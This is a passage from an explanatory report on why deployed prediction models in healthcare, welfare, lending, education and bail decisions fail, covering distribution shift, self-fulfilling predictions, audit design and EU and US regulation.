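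The performance of other sepsis models in new hospitals is also uncertain. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies and calculated an average AUC of 0.91. They estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could have an AUC anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. A hospital that buys a model based on the average therefore knows little about how well it will perform there. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of Epic's model in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues.

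### Testing for a shift

The simplest test compares each feature's distribution in the old and new data. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) include this comparison in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, a study of intensive-care records from Boston and Amsterdam. They first had to convert measurements to common units and discard records they could not convert. Without that step, a difference in record-keeping can look like a difference between patients, and it can mislead the model as a real difference between patients would.

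Comparing features one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. For example, half of the applicants in each of two towns might have high incomes, and half might have large debts. If the high earners have the large debts in one town and the low earners have them in the other, income and debt each have the same distribution in both towns. Ben-David and colleagues describe a procedure that can detect this kind of change, using a classifier that looks at all the features together.

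1. The developer takes equal numbers of old and new records and labels each one "old" or "new".
2. The developer trains a classifier to guess the label from the features.
3. The developer adds the classifier's error rate on old records to its error rate on new ones. A total near 1 means that it is guessing, and a total near 0 means that the two sets are easy to tell apart.

The distance between the two sets is 2(1 − total). For the lender's home town and the seaside town, the best classifier labels everyone without a steady job "new". It is wrong about 50% of home applicants and 20% of seaside applicants, so the total is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the distance is 2(1 − 0.7) = 0.6. Half of that distance is 0.3, which matches the 30 points in the earlier calculation. The classifier may also pick up harmless differences, such as a new application form, and it would detect no problem in the factory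 town.

The factory town's problem shows up only in outcomes, so an organisation also has to track calibration. This means grouping people by score, waiting for their outcomes and comparing the predicted rate with the actual one. If 100 people have scores of about 30% and only three or four have the outcome, the error is obvious. Smaller changes take longer to detect. With 1,000 borrowers, a rise in defaults from 8% to 10% is only a little more than twice the standard error. A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a lender may wait years for a default and never learns about the applicants it refused.

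The pattern of errors helps to identify the shift. If the actual odds differ from the predicted odds by the same factor at every score, the base rate has probably changed and the calculation above will correct the scores. If the errors vary from one kind of person to another, the developer needs to refit the model. A lower AUC alone doesn't show that the model needs refitting, because AUC also falls when the people being scored become more alike. For sepsis within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients are at high risk. They found no drift in the weekly AUC, but they tracked it for less than six months.

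When only a few new outcomes are available, the developer can combine them with the old data. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a rule that minimises

*α* × (error on new data) + (1 − *α*) × (error on old data).

A larger *α* gives more weight to the few cases from the right setting and less to the many from the wrong one. The best value depends on how many cases there are from each setting and how much the settings differ. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study of the pretrial tool, recommends that courts recalibrate their scores regularly. But he told The Appeal that many do not collect the data this requires, and he doubted that many judges or prosecutors know how often defendants in their own courts fail to appear.

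## Can an accurate prediction still lead to a bad decision?

An organisation can recalibrate its rule until the predictions are accurate and still make bad decisions with them, for two reasons. First, acting on a prediction can change the outcome, so a forecast of failure can help cause the failure. Second, the people at highest risk are not always those who would benefit most from help.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

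In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a case based on Austria's employment service. A model predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and caseworkers use the scores to fill a limited number of training places. Some policymakers want to withhold places from people at high risk because they think training would be wasted on them. Under this policy, a jobseeker with a high score gets no training and stays unemployed, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

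Suppose an office serves 100 jobseekers with steady work histories and 100 with long gaps. Training helps both groups, but helps the second much more.

| Work history | Stay unemployed without training | Stay unemployed with training |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30% | 25% |
| Long gaps | 80% | 50% |

The office has always trained everyone, so its model learns risks of 25% and 50%. To save money, the office then stops training the people with gaps. The number who stay unemployed rises from 75 to 105, but the model's AUC also rises, from 0.63 to 0.78, because the two groups' risks now differ more.

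Calibration reveals a problem at first, because the model predicted that 50% of people with gaps would stay unemployed and 80% did. But if the office treats this as ordinary drift and refits the model, the model will predict 80% and pass every accuracy check. If caseworkers had already kept these people out of job training before the office had a model, it would have predicted 80% from the start and no check would have failed.

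AUC can also fall when a change helps people. If the office had trained nobody and then began training only the people with gaps, the number who stay unemployed would fall from 110 to 80, while the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. Someone who judged both changes by AUC would reverse this one and keep the one that did harm.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result for a model with one yes-or-no feature. If everyone used to get the same treatment, the treatment helps both groups, and the new rule reserves it for people with better prospects, then the AUC stays the same or rises. They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions.

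*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. If this rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, fewer of them will survive. Even if the machine later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

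### Predictions that fail because people act on them

Zezulka and Genin recount that researchers in Pittsburgh found the opposite problem in data on pneumonia. A model meant to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma, which was surprising because asthma is also a lung disease. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the model to send low-risk patients home, the asthma patients would have lost the care that made them low-risk, and more of them would have died.

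A test on held-out records would not have prevented this, because asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. But the failure would have become visible once the model was in use and patients with low scores began to die. Zezulka and Genin therefore consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk more insidious, because when the predicted harm occurs, the prediction looks correct and the harm seems unavoidable.

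Self-defeating predictions can also be desirable. A school that warns that a pupil is at high risk of dropping out wants the warning to turn out wrong.

### Rules that change the data they learn from

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of such cases. It starts from the fact that the data depend on the rule. If *θ* stands for the weights in a rule, *D*(*θ*) is the data that result when people are subject to that rule. The theory applies to predictions that direct police patrols, and it also covers the special case of strategic classification, in which people change their features.

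A bank may charge riskier borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 6% of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate. If the bank predicts 6%, then 8.4% default. If it then refits the model and predicts 8.4%, about 9.4% default. With further refitting, the predictions settle at 10%, where the predicted and actual rates match (6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10).

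Perdomo and colleagues call a rule stable if it has the lowest average error on the data it produces. Retraining a stable rule returns the same rule. They prove that repeated retraining always converges to a single stable rule if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

- *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to the rule. It is the furthest the data can move for each unit of change in the weights.
- *γ* measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best weights. If *γ* is large, the data pin down the best rule firmly.
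- *β* limits how much the slope of the error can change when a data point or the weights change by one unit. If *β* is large, a small change in the data can move the best weights a long way.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most *εβ*/*γ*. The bank uses squared error, so *γ* and *β* are both 2, and *ε* is 0.4. Its distance from 10% therefore shrinks from 4 points to 1.6 and then to 0.64. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate instead of 0.4, the predictions would rise with every round until they reached 100%. Perdomo and colleagues also show that whenever the condition fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

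A stable rule need not be good for anyone. The bank's prediction of 10% is correct, but four of every ten defaults happen only because the bank acted on it. The stable rule also isn't the most accurate. Its average squared error is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If the bank predicted no risk and charged everyone the lowest rate, defaults would fall to 6% and the error to 0.06.

When the data respond weakly to the rule, the stable rule is close to the most accurate one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the stable rule is the least accurate of all when *ε* is more than half of *γ*/*β*. If *ε* is also below *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to that rule.

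Choosing the most accurate rule would not solve the problem either, because a rule can become more accurate by making people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that a firm with enough influence may profit from steering people's behaviour. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that one can always predict social events accurately, regardless of how the predictions affect them, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

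The theory also assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome after each round. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine a lender that learns only whether accepted applicants repaid. In their simplest example, all applicants would repay, but 90% have a feature that the lender's first rule counts against them. The lender accepts only the other 10%, sees them all repay, and increases the weight on the feature to the maximum allowed. With complete data, the best permitted weight would have been zero. The error is as large as it can be, even though nobody responds to the rule.

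They propose setting lower and upper limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then choosing the rule that does best in roughly the worst case within those limits. They prove that retraining this way keeps the rule within a certain distance of the stable rule that complete data would give, although the rule may keep changing. The distance is smaller when the lender rejects fewer people or can set narrower limits.

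In a lending simulation based on American credit scores, this method came closer to the full-data rule than the alternatives tested. However, the main comparison assumed that the lender knows how quickly the chance of repayment changes between similar applicants. A lender can't learn this from records of accepted applicants and would have to estimate it, for instance by accepting a few people at random. The method also aims for the stable rule, which may itself be bad.

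### High risk and high benefit

Even if predictions had no effect on outcomes, ranking people by risk could direct help to the wrong people. Suppose an agency can help one of two people avoid eviction.

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

Under a rule that ranks people by risk, Ana, at 90%, gets help before Ben, at 50%. If there were 100 places, giving them all to people like Ana would prevent about five evictions, while giving them to people like Ben would prevent about 30. Both risk scores can be perfectly accurate, but they don't measure how much each person's risk would fall with help.

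Van Amsterdam and colleagues give an example from radiotherapy. A hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients needless side effects, so it gives radiotherapy only to the patients a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the patients who benefit least.

Risk is a good guide to who will benefit most when help reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points and an 8% risk by two. Swiss employment records suggest that training can follow a similar pattern. Zezulka and Genin found in earlier work that high-risk jobseekers tended to benefit more from training, although they had been less likely to get places on the most effective programmes. Giving them priority would reduce the gap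 between men's and women's job prospects without increasing long-term unemployment overall. In that case, policymakers who want efficiency and those who want to help the worst-off should give priority to the same people.

When the two aims conflict, an agency can still defend helping the worst-off first. It may believe that a gain matters more when it goes to someone in a worse position, or that people in the greatest need have a claim to help even if the help is less likely to work. To choose Ana over Ben, the agency must consider preventing her eviction at least six times as important as preventing his. The help may also be valuable even if it doesn't prevent the eviction, for example if it includes advice that makes the eviction less damaging. None of these reasons applies if the agency's stated aim is to prevent as many evictions as possible.

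### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Since 2012 Wisconsin has used a model to predict which pupils will finish high school on time. The model uses more than 40 features, including test scores and family income, to label each pupil in grades 5 to 8 as low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools prioritize the high-risk group, about 11% of pupils.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. About 97% of low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The AUC was 0.80. But the scores exaggerated the risk of dropping out, especially for White pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, the model predicted about a 35% chance for White pupils and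 60% for others, so a school that worked through pupils from highest to lowest predicted risk would have reached the White pupils first.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs. These pupils had almost the same scores but different labels, so any jump in the graduation rate there probably came from the label. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The estimate for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7. The labels may have helped considerably or not at all. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far below the cut-off, who are at the highest risk.

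Perdomo and colleagues then built a model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils it ranked most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of the equivalent group chosen by a model that also used facts about each pupil. If help raises the graduation rate of either group by five percentage points, about 360 more pupils graduate in a year group of 65,000. The researchers conclude that Wisconsin's main difficulty is finding help that works rather than identifying the pupils who need it.

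This argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. The researchers saw no sign that it works better for some types of pupil than for others, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule that out. The school-based list would also miss struggling pupils in good schools.

### The Georgia State advising trial

*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports the six-year results of a trial, led by Georgia State University, of a programme that combined predictions with help from an adviser. In 2016, 11 American universities randomly assigned 10,946 students from low-income families, or whose parents had not completed college, to the programme or to ordinary advising. Students in the programme got an additional or dedicated adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students at the start. The adviser helped them plan their degrees and contacted them when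 a data system showed signs of trouble.

| | Graduated, programme | Graduated, ordinary advising |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | 70% | 70% |
| Georgia State | 68% | 61% |
| Black students at Georgia State | 70% | 55% |
| Other students at Georgia State | 69% | 68% |

In its review, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)*, Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the trial, considers the trial well conducted. The overall result is therefore good evidence that the programme, as most of these universities ran it, did not raise graduation rates.

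The seven-point gain at Georgia State is less certain. It is based on 964 students and has a *p*-value of 0.018, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.8% of the time if the programme had no effect there. If it had no effect at any of the 11 universities, the chance of at least one such result would be about 18%. But Georgia State differed from the other universities because it had developed the approach and continued the programme for all six years, while the others stopped after three.

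Georgia State also ran the programme differently. The programme's advisers were its students' only advisers, while eight other universities gave students a programme adviser on top of their existing one, which confused students and annoyed some existing advisers. A few universities had no working alert system in the first half of the trial, and six lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year. Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere, but Rossman and colleagues judged its alerts and student support to be better. The trial tested advisers, degree plans and alerts together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed.

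### From predicting to helping

A prediction helps only if it changes someone's decision and the new decision leads to a better result. If a school flags 1,000 pupils, acts on half the flags, and raises those pupils' chance of graduating by four percentage points, it gains 20 graduates. If the help has no effect, it gains none, however accurate the flags are. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that organisations should evaluate a prediction system as a change in policy, by its effect on people's outcomes. Estimating benefit instead of risk isn't enough by itself. In the jobseekers' pilot, the tool recommended programmes by their estimated effect, but caseworkers largely ignored it.

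Zezulka and Genin propose predicting each person's outcome under each available decision. For a jobseeker with long gaps in employment, the office would report a risk of 80% without training and 50% with it. Officials could use these figures whether they want to reduce unemployment or help the worst-off, and they would see that the 80% risk is not inevitable. But to estimate both figures, the office needs records of similar people who received different decisions. For example, a hospital that has always sent asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care has no record of how they would do at home.

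## How can one tell which failure a deployed system has?

Different failures can produce the same symptom. Suppose a city uses a learned rule to flag welfare applications that probably contain serious errors. Among people whose applications are correct, the rule flags 15% of newcomers to the city but 10% of established residents. The training data may contain too few newcomers, past investigators may have treated newcomers more harshly, or newcomers' files may contain too little information. Each cause needs a different repair, and the two error rates don't show which cause produced the gap.

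The score may be sound and still produce the gap. Suppose the rule flags incomplete applications, and that in both groups 30% of these contain a serious error, compared with 5% of complete ones. If 13% of residents' applications and 19% of newcomers' are incomplete, then for every 1,000 applicants in each group the rule wrongly flags 91 of 918 honest residents (10%) and 133 of 903 honest newcomers (15%). Yet a flagged application has the same 30% chance of containing a serious error in either group. The city may decide that this burden is unfair, but recalibrating the score won't remove it.

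In practice, a gap in error rates between groups can have several causes at once. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model and found that it flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not develop sepsis, compared with 0.8% of those under 34. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%), so one would expect more flags. But the score was also worse at separating older patients who developed sepsis from those who did not (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.87 for the younger group).

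### Six checks, in order

The city can check the possible causes of the newcomers' 15% one at a time. It first has to find out whether it can trust the recorded outcomes, because the last two checks compare scores with them.

1. Is the group rare in the training data? The city counts the newcomers, refits the rule with more weight on their records, and tests it on newcomers kept out of the fitting. If their errors fall, the original rule was averaging over a real difference between the groups. This check needs the training records and each person's group.
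2. Are the group's outcomes recorded? The city investigates a random sample of applications that officials had let through. If newcomers in this sample make far fewer errors than investigated newcomers with the same recorded facts, and residents show no such difference, missing outcomes can explain the gap. This check needs a log of who was investigated, as well as the new investigations.
3. Is the target biased? New reviewers judge a sample of old files without seeing the original verdict or where the applicant came from. If they find fewer serious errors than the records show for newcomers but not for residents, the rule has learned the investigators' harshness. The files must contain enough detail for someone to judge them again.
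4. Do people game the inputs? Residents may have learned from neighbours or advisers how to avoid a flag, while newcomers have not. In that case residents' scores will have fallen since people found out about the rule, although their real error rate has not. The city needs dated scores and an outside source, such as bank records, to check the answers against.
5. Is the signal weak? If newcomers' scores are right on average but bunched together, their files probably contain too little information. The city can collect extra facts about a sample of newcomers and see whether the errors fall.
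6. Has the base rate changed? The city compares predicted and actual odds at each score. If newcomers' actual odds are lower than predicted by the same factor at every score, errors have become rarer among them, and the city can correct the scores without refitting the rule. This check needs recent outcomes.

Another easy check is when the gap appeared. A gap present when the rule was launched suggests a problem with the data, the target or the signal, whereas one that appeared later suggests gaming or a changed population.

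The city should complete the list even if an early check finds a problem, because fixing one step doesn't show that the others are sound. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps between a test score and a decision to the spans of a bridge, since the conclusion fails if any one of them does.

### How many people an audit needs

An audit can miss a real gap because it covers too few people. Suppose the city wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 10%, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The standard formula gives the number of honest applicants it needs in each group:

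(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. To detect a gap half as large, 12.5% against 10%, the city would need about 2,500 people in each group.

Only people whose applications are correct count towards the 680. If nine in ten newcomers' applications are correct, the city must check about 760 newcomers. If newcomers make up 5% of applicants and the city samples at random from all applicants, it must check about 15,000 people. A difference of the same size in the share of errors missed is harder to detect, because only people who did make an error count. The city would have to investigate about 6,800 newcomers, most of whom it has no reason to suspect.

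A favourable result can also be luck. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to equalise approvals between men and women, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap between men and women of 20 percentage points, about twice that of the other types. But in one division its gap was only 6.7 points, which made it look the fairest of the four. A developer who reported only that division could, deliberately or not, present the least fair model as the fairest. In another experiment, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points when the researchers moved the model from one part of Boston to another. They recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run.

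### Correcting for missing outcomes and a new population together

Two of the causes often occur together. For example, a hospital thinking of buying a model may have patients unlike those in the seller's data, and the seller may know the outcomes only of patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a method for estimating the model's error at the hospital before anyone there uses it.

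Suppose half the patients in the old hospital are elderly. Doctors there tested 90% of younger patients for a heart condition but only 30% of elderly ones. The model is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of elderly ones. In the new hospital, 80% of patients are elderly, so the true error rate there will be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

| What the analyst corrects for | Estimated error in the new hospital |
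|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Untested patients only | 20% |
| The different mix of patients only | 21% |
| Both | 26% |

To correct for both, the analyst gives each tested patient two weights and multiplies them. Elderly patients are 1.6 times as common in the new hospital as in the old one, where only 30% of them were tested, so each tested elderly patient counts 1.6/0.3 = 5.3 times. Each tested younger patient counts 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times.

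The full method also uses the features of each patient in the new hospital to predict the model's error for that patient, then uses the weighted patients to correct those predictions. This makes the final estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either the weights or the predicted errors. If each is off by 10%, the estimate is off by only about 1%.

The method rests on four assumptions.

- Among patients with the same recorded features, doctors chose whom to test as if at random.
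- Patients with the same features have the same risk in both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of being tested in the old hospital.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common in the new hospital than in the old one.

The data can't confirm the first two assumptions. The first fails if doctors respond to signs they don't record, as the loan officers who interviewed applicants did. The second fails in a place like the factory town, where the relationship between features and outcomes has changed. When Ulichney and Coston simulated these two violations, every method they tried, including their own, became more biased as the violation grew.

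Another test of the method used American intensive-care records. With real patients but simulated outcomes, its estimates had the least bias in all three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones. With real laboratory results, the estimates for some conditions varied considerably with the correction used, but the true errors are unknown, so this test can't show which estimate was right. An auditor can apply the same method to a single group, such as newcomers, if it has enough recorded outcomes.

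### One alert or one hospital stay

An apparent failure can also come from a change in what the evaluator counts. The sepsis model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated it in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays in 2024.

| | AUC | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| One result for each stay | 0.86 | 6 |
| One result for each prediction | 0.62 | 24 |

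The first row uses a patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never had sepsis. The second row is calculated hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

The first method, counting by stay, overstates the model's performance. If a patient sets off false alerts on the first, second and fourth days and a correct one on the sixth, shortly before sepsis begins, this method records one success and ignores the three false alerts. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to set off a false alert.

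Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a while after one fires, so an early false alert can silence a later correct one. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Whether to count by stay or by prediction depends on the question. Counting by stay shows how many patients with sepsis get a warning, while counting by prediction is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond each time. Per-prediction results also vary with the time window and the hospital. Other studies of this version, one of them using a locally trained model, found per-prediction AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. A hospital that compares a seller's per-stay figure with its own per-prediction figure could easily conclude that its patients are different and retrain a model that hasn't changed.

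### Testing the rule with the people who use it

An organisation can first run a rule silently, scoring real cases without showing anyone the scores. Tuttle and colleagues studied the sepsis model this way, so its alerts could not have influenced the doctors. Silent running tests the score under current conditions, but the organisation needs an experiment to find out what people will do with the score.

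*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that randomised whether a judge saw the score. The researchers can measure how the score changes the number of mistakes, even though nobody knows how defendants who faced cash bail would have behaved if released without it.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
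| Released without bail, missed court | 150 | 140 |
| Released without bail, appeared | 600 | 580 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 280 |

Because cases were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would appear if released without bail. The judge with the score released 20 fewer of them, so 20 more must have faced bail unnecessarily. The score therefore prevented 10 missed court dates and caused 20 unnecessary demands for bail, although the total number of unnecessary demands is unknown. Showing the score is worthwhile only if a missed court date is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail.

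This reasoning requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result, or if seeing scores in some cases changed how the judge decided the others.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the score came from the Public Safety Assessment. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. These are interim results from one county, and the analysis counts cash bail as a single decision, although some defendants pay and are released.

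The researchers also asked what would happen if the court simply followed the tool, but they could calculate only a range. D'Amour (2025) explains why in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, using the example of a lender he once worked for. The lender had no repayment records for loans that its officers had refused but the model would grant. In Dane County, the judge without the score imposed bail against the tool's recommendation of release in 9.4% of all cases. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the missing outcomes in these cases leave a range about 19 percentage points wide, though combining both halves of the experiment narrows it.

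The range was still narrow enough to show that the tool alone would do worse than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would impose unnecessary bail more often. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These results are compatible with the New York study, in which an algorithm outperformed judges, because the tools and the courts were different. The Dane County result also depends on the cut-offs that turn scores into recommendations, and a tool with badly chosen cut-offs can still rank people well.

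### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 features, none of them gender or nationality, and learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
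|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that wrongful investigations would burden each group equally. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. This difference in recorded base rates therefore explains some of the gap between the groups' results. But the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, so the base rates may also reflect bias.

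The city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, and corrected it by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities who had been found worth investigating, and more weight to similar Western applicants. In the test data, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

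In 2023 Amsterdam used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live welfare applications. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications worth investigating, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on consultants.

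The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the true rate among applicants was also 7% and nothing else had changed, the model's cut-off of 0.56 would have corresponded to a real risk of only about 9%. The true rate is uncertain because caseworkers flag some people wrongly and miss others, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

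The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, the reweighting may have gone too far, and chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, an audit would need about 3,200 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it wrongly flagged 30% of men and the ratio between the sexes were the same, about 800 of each sex would be enough, which is roughly the size of the whole pilot.

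The pilot also didn't show whether the model was less fair than the caseworkers. An earlier check had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. But the model replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city had no current figures for caseworkers to compare with the model's. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have provided those figures.

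### What outsiders can find out

People without access to a system can test it by submitting matched applications, as the audits of hiring models do, but this doesn't show how often the system is wrong. Comparing the share of each group that is selected, as New York City's mandatory audits of hiring tools do, is also inconclusive. In the example of incomplete applications, the rule flags 19% of newcomers and 13% of residents even though its scores are correct.

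A public description of a system can reveal a questionable target or an input that people can manipulate. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes how Smart Check used facts about housing, income, assets and earlier benefits to predict which applications were worth investigating. The entry gives no error rates. It is marked "out of use" but still lists fairer treatment and better selection than by staff among the model's advantages, and the pilot found neither.

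Outsiders with a copy of the model can score invented applicants and see which facts raise the risk score. *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes Lighthouse Reports' audit of a similar system in Rotterdam, for which the organisation spent two years seeking the training data, the model file and the code. With these, an auditor could count the people in each group and refit the model, but would also need later outcomes to measure errors among the people the system now scores.

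Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual outcomes. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier division of the data into training and test sets. The totals also covered gender and nationality separately, so the journalists could not tell whether the model treated migrant women worse than either migrant men or Dutch women.

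## What does the law require of these systems, and which failures does it miss?

The European Union regulates some AI systems much as it regulates machinery, with duties that a maker must meet before selling the product. It also gives people rights over decisions computers make about them. The United States relies mainly on discrimination law, which is about differences between groups. Legislators did not write these laws with the failures in this report in mind, so the table pairs each failure with the closest duty.

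| Failure | European Union | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Sufficiently representative data | Discrimination law, if results are unequal |
| Outcomes never recorded | Identify gaps in the data | No specific duty |
| Stand-in target | State what the data are meant to measure | Validate a hiring test, if results are unequal |
| Manipulable inputs | Resist inputs designed to cause mistakes | No specific duty |
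| Weak signal | "Appropriate" accuracy | Statistical soundness, for credit scores that use age |
| Changed setting | Monitoring after release | Periodic revalidation of the same credit scores |
| Decisions that do no good | Proof of benefit, for medical devices | No general duty |

### Unrepresentative data, feedback and changed settings

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, help public bodies decide who gets benefits, or help the police judge who may offend. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

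Article 10 will require training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the system will operate. A lender that used its home-town model in the seaside town would have to consider whether its old records fit the new applicants.

Article 10 requires more than representative data, which did little for the minority in the dosing example. Developers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to do so. They must also identify gaps in the data, such as a bank's lack of repayment records for applicants it refused. The Act doesn't say how to fill that gap. It doesn't require the bank to lend to a random few of the applicants it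 would otherwise refuse, or to publish the range of default rates consistent with its records.

Under Article 15, the maker of a system that continues to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of a feedback loop, in which biased outputs shape the system's future inputs. A model that a developer refits by hand once a year may not count as one that continues to learn, although its records can drift in the same way. Article 10 partly addresses this problem by requiring developers who check for bias to pay special attention to outputs that influence later inputs. Software that directs police patrols, the standard example of a feedback loop, may still escape both articles, because the Act's entries on policing concern assessments of people and this software scores places.

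The Act relies on monitoring to catch failures that appear when a system's setting changes. A high-risk system must keep an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and its maker must state that level in the instructions. The maker must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as customers use it. Customers must monitor the system too and report serious problems. These duties would have given the maker of a sepsis model a legal reason to find out that it did worse in some hospitals than in others. But they don't require each hospital to check, before it starts using the model, whether about 30% of its own patients with a score of 30% develop sepsis.

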